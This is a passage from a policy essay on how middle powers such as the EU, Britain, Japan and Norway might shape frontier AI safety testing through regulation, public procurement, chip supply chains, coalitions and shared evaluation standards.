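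He also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", which makes such rules harder to pass in the country where they would matter most. A middle power has limited influence in Washington, and if its government uses that influence to promote frontier safety, the whole world shares the benefit. Its voters may prefer that it use the influence to protect their own jobs or security.

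Instead, Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate on how their own countries use AI and cope with its effects. They could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and other misuse, and prepare for AI to move income from local workers to American companies, whose profits they may be unable to tax and redistribute. He thinks they could return to influencing developers only after becoming economically and strategically stronger.

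The American request about AISI supports much of Leicht's argument. The administration could interrupt Britain's access without passing a law or imposing a tariff. But AISI regained its access, and it had never tried to force developers to do anything; it offers them tests they find useful. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest against binding rules and treaties, and weaker against voluntary testing. His point about publicity also favours technical work that few politicians notice, such as shared software and ISO standards.

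He also understates what the Code requires. California's law requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, whereas the Code requires developers to use them, with exceptions. It is too early to judge his forecast about enforcement, since the EU has not yet fined anyone or ordered a change to a model.

A country that governs only its own use of AI is also still exposed to its use abroad. Norway can decide which models its hospitals buy, but it can't stop someone in another country from using a model to make a virus that reaches Norway. Leicht would answer that Norway should invest in its defences. Defences would limit the damage, but testing the model before release might prevent it at much lower cost.

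### Using public contracts

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as customers they can ask for a test without passing a law that binds the whole market. Japan's purchasing rules and New South Wales's checks for its own agencies show that governments are willing to set such conditions for their own use of AI. These measures would be evidence of influence over frontier developers only if a company ran a new test or changed a model to win a contract.

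Brookings argues for joint purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, or 13.6% of the bloc's GDP. That is 200 times the €10 billion of public money behind the EU's planned AI computing centres. Japan and South Korea would add to the total. Joint purchasing raises the profit a developer expects from a market (V in the earlier worked example), so a test is less likely to drive the developer away.

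But only a small part of that €2 trillion is spent on AI. Brookings also wants governments to use the money to build up European and Asian suppliers of industrial AI, not to make OpenAI run more evaluations. The two aims could conflict, because a developer that expects to lose contracts to local firms has less reason to do what the buyers ask.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement and EU rules also restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers. A test that every supplier has to pass should be easier to defend legally than a preference for local companies.

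Brookings draws a lesson from two earlier European projects. The aircraft maker Airbus had customers with binding orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a project for a shared European data and cloud system, had a standards association, diffuse leadership and little capital, and it never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies. Ten governments that merely encouraged their agencies to ask for a common AI test would be repeating the mistake of Gaia-X. To interest a developer, they would need to put the same clause requiring the test in contracts they had already decided to sign.

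### Chips and the machines that make them

American AI depends on equipment from middle powers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Europe, Japan and South Korea supply optics, wafers and memory. In theory, these countries could make access to these goods conditional on better testing.

The best-documented use of this position served American policy. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and it restricted sales of some older ones in 2023. American export rules can also apply to equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Netherlands does not fully control the trade.

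Middle powers also depend on US technology. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to use their supply-chain positions for coercion, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides.

Leicht is more sceptical still. He discusses a proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations concerned with AI risk, for middle powers to threaten critical digital infrastructure unless the United States changes course. He praises the organisations for admitting how much pressure would be needed, but considers the plan politically impossible because each country could gain by abandoning the others.

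An embargo on chipmaking machines would also be a poor way to change an AI evaluation. Factories could keep making chips on the machines they already have, so AI developers might not feel the effect for a year or more, while ASML would lose sales immediately. A government that stopped the trade over the details of an evaluation could also no longer use the threat of an embargo in a more serious dispute.

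### Acting together

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Cyber defence is only a partial parallel, because a country can act alone on a warning about an attack, whereas a shared AI test also needs a developer to cooperate.

ASEAN's change to the humidity test for medicines is better evidence that countries can alter a global testing standard by acting together. But no great power had a strong reason to object to that change, which may not be true of the changes a coalition seeks in AI testing.

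Middle powers often disagree about how closely to follow the United States. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, which Japan and South Korea had already joined. The White House interrupted AISI's access, then reversed its decision. Published accounts credit the reversal to Britain's own lobbying and mention no joint protest. A joint protest might have shown that other countries also valued independent tests, though some may have hoped to take Britain's place in line for access.

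### Developers' interest in a single test

A company that sells in many countries would rather pass one test than a different test in each. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, proposes that governments agree on compatible specifications for tests, on standards of evidence and on qualifications for evaluators. Governments would then recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent.

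Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of true frontier models before release. This goes well beyond the Paris Call, which Microsoft signed. The company could gain commercially, since complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with many, and the burden falls more heavily on smaller rivals. That doesn't make the proposal bad, and small states have a better chance of getting a change that a large company wants than one that every company resists.

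If "equivalent" means equivalent to the American test, small states will save companies money without influencing what the test contains. A country that wants to add prompts in Swahili or Thai would have to do so while governments are still writing the common specifications. If it introduced its own requirement later, Microsoft and other developers could object that it was breaking up the single test.

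So far, most of the evidence that developers are interested comes from their proposals. No developer is publicly known to have accepted Scale AI's offer to share one set of results with the International Network's institutes. Microsoft could make its proposal more credible by sending one full evaluation of its next model to several governments and asking each what is missing.
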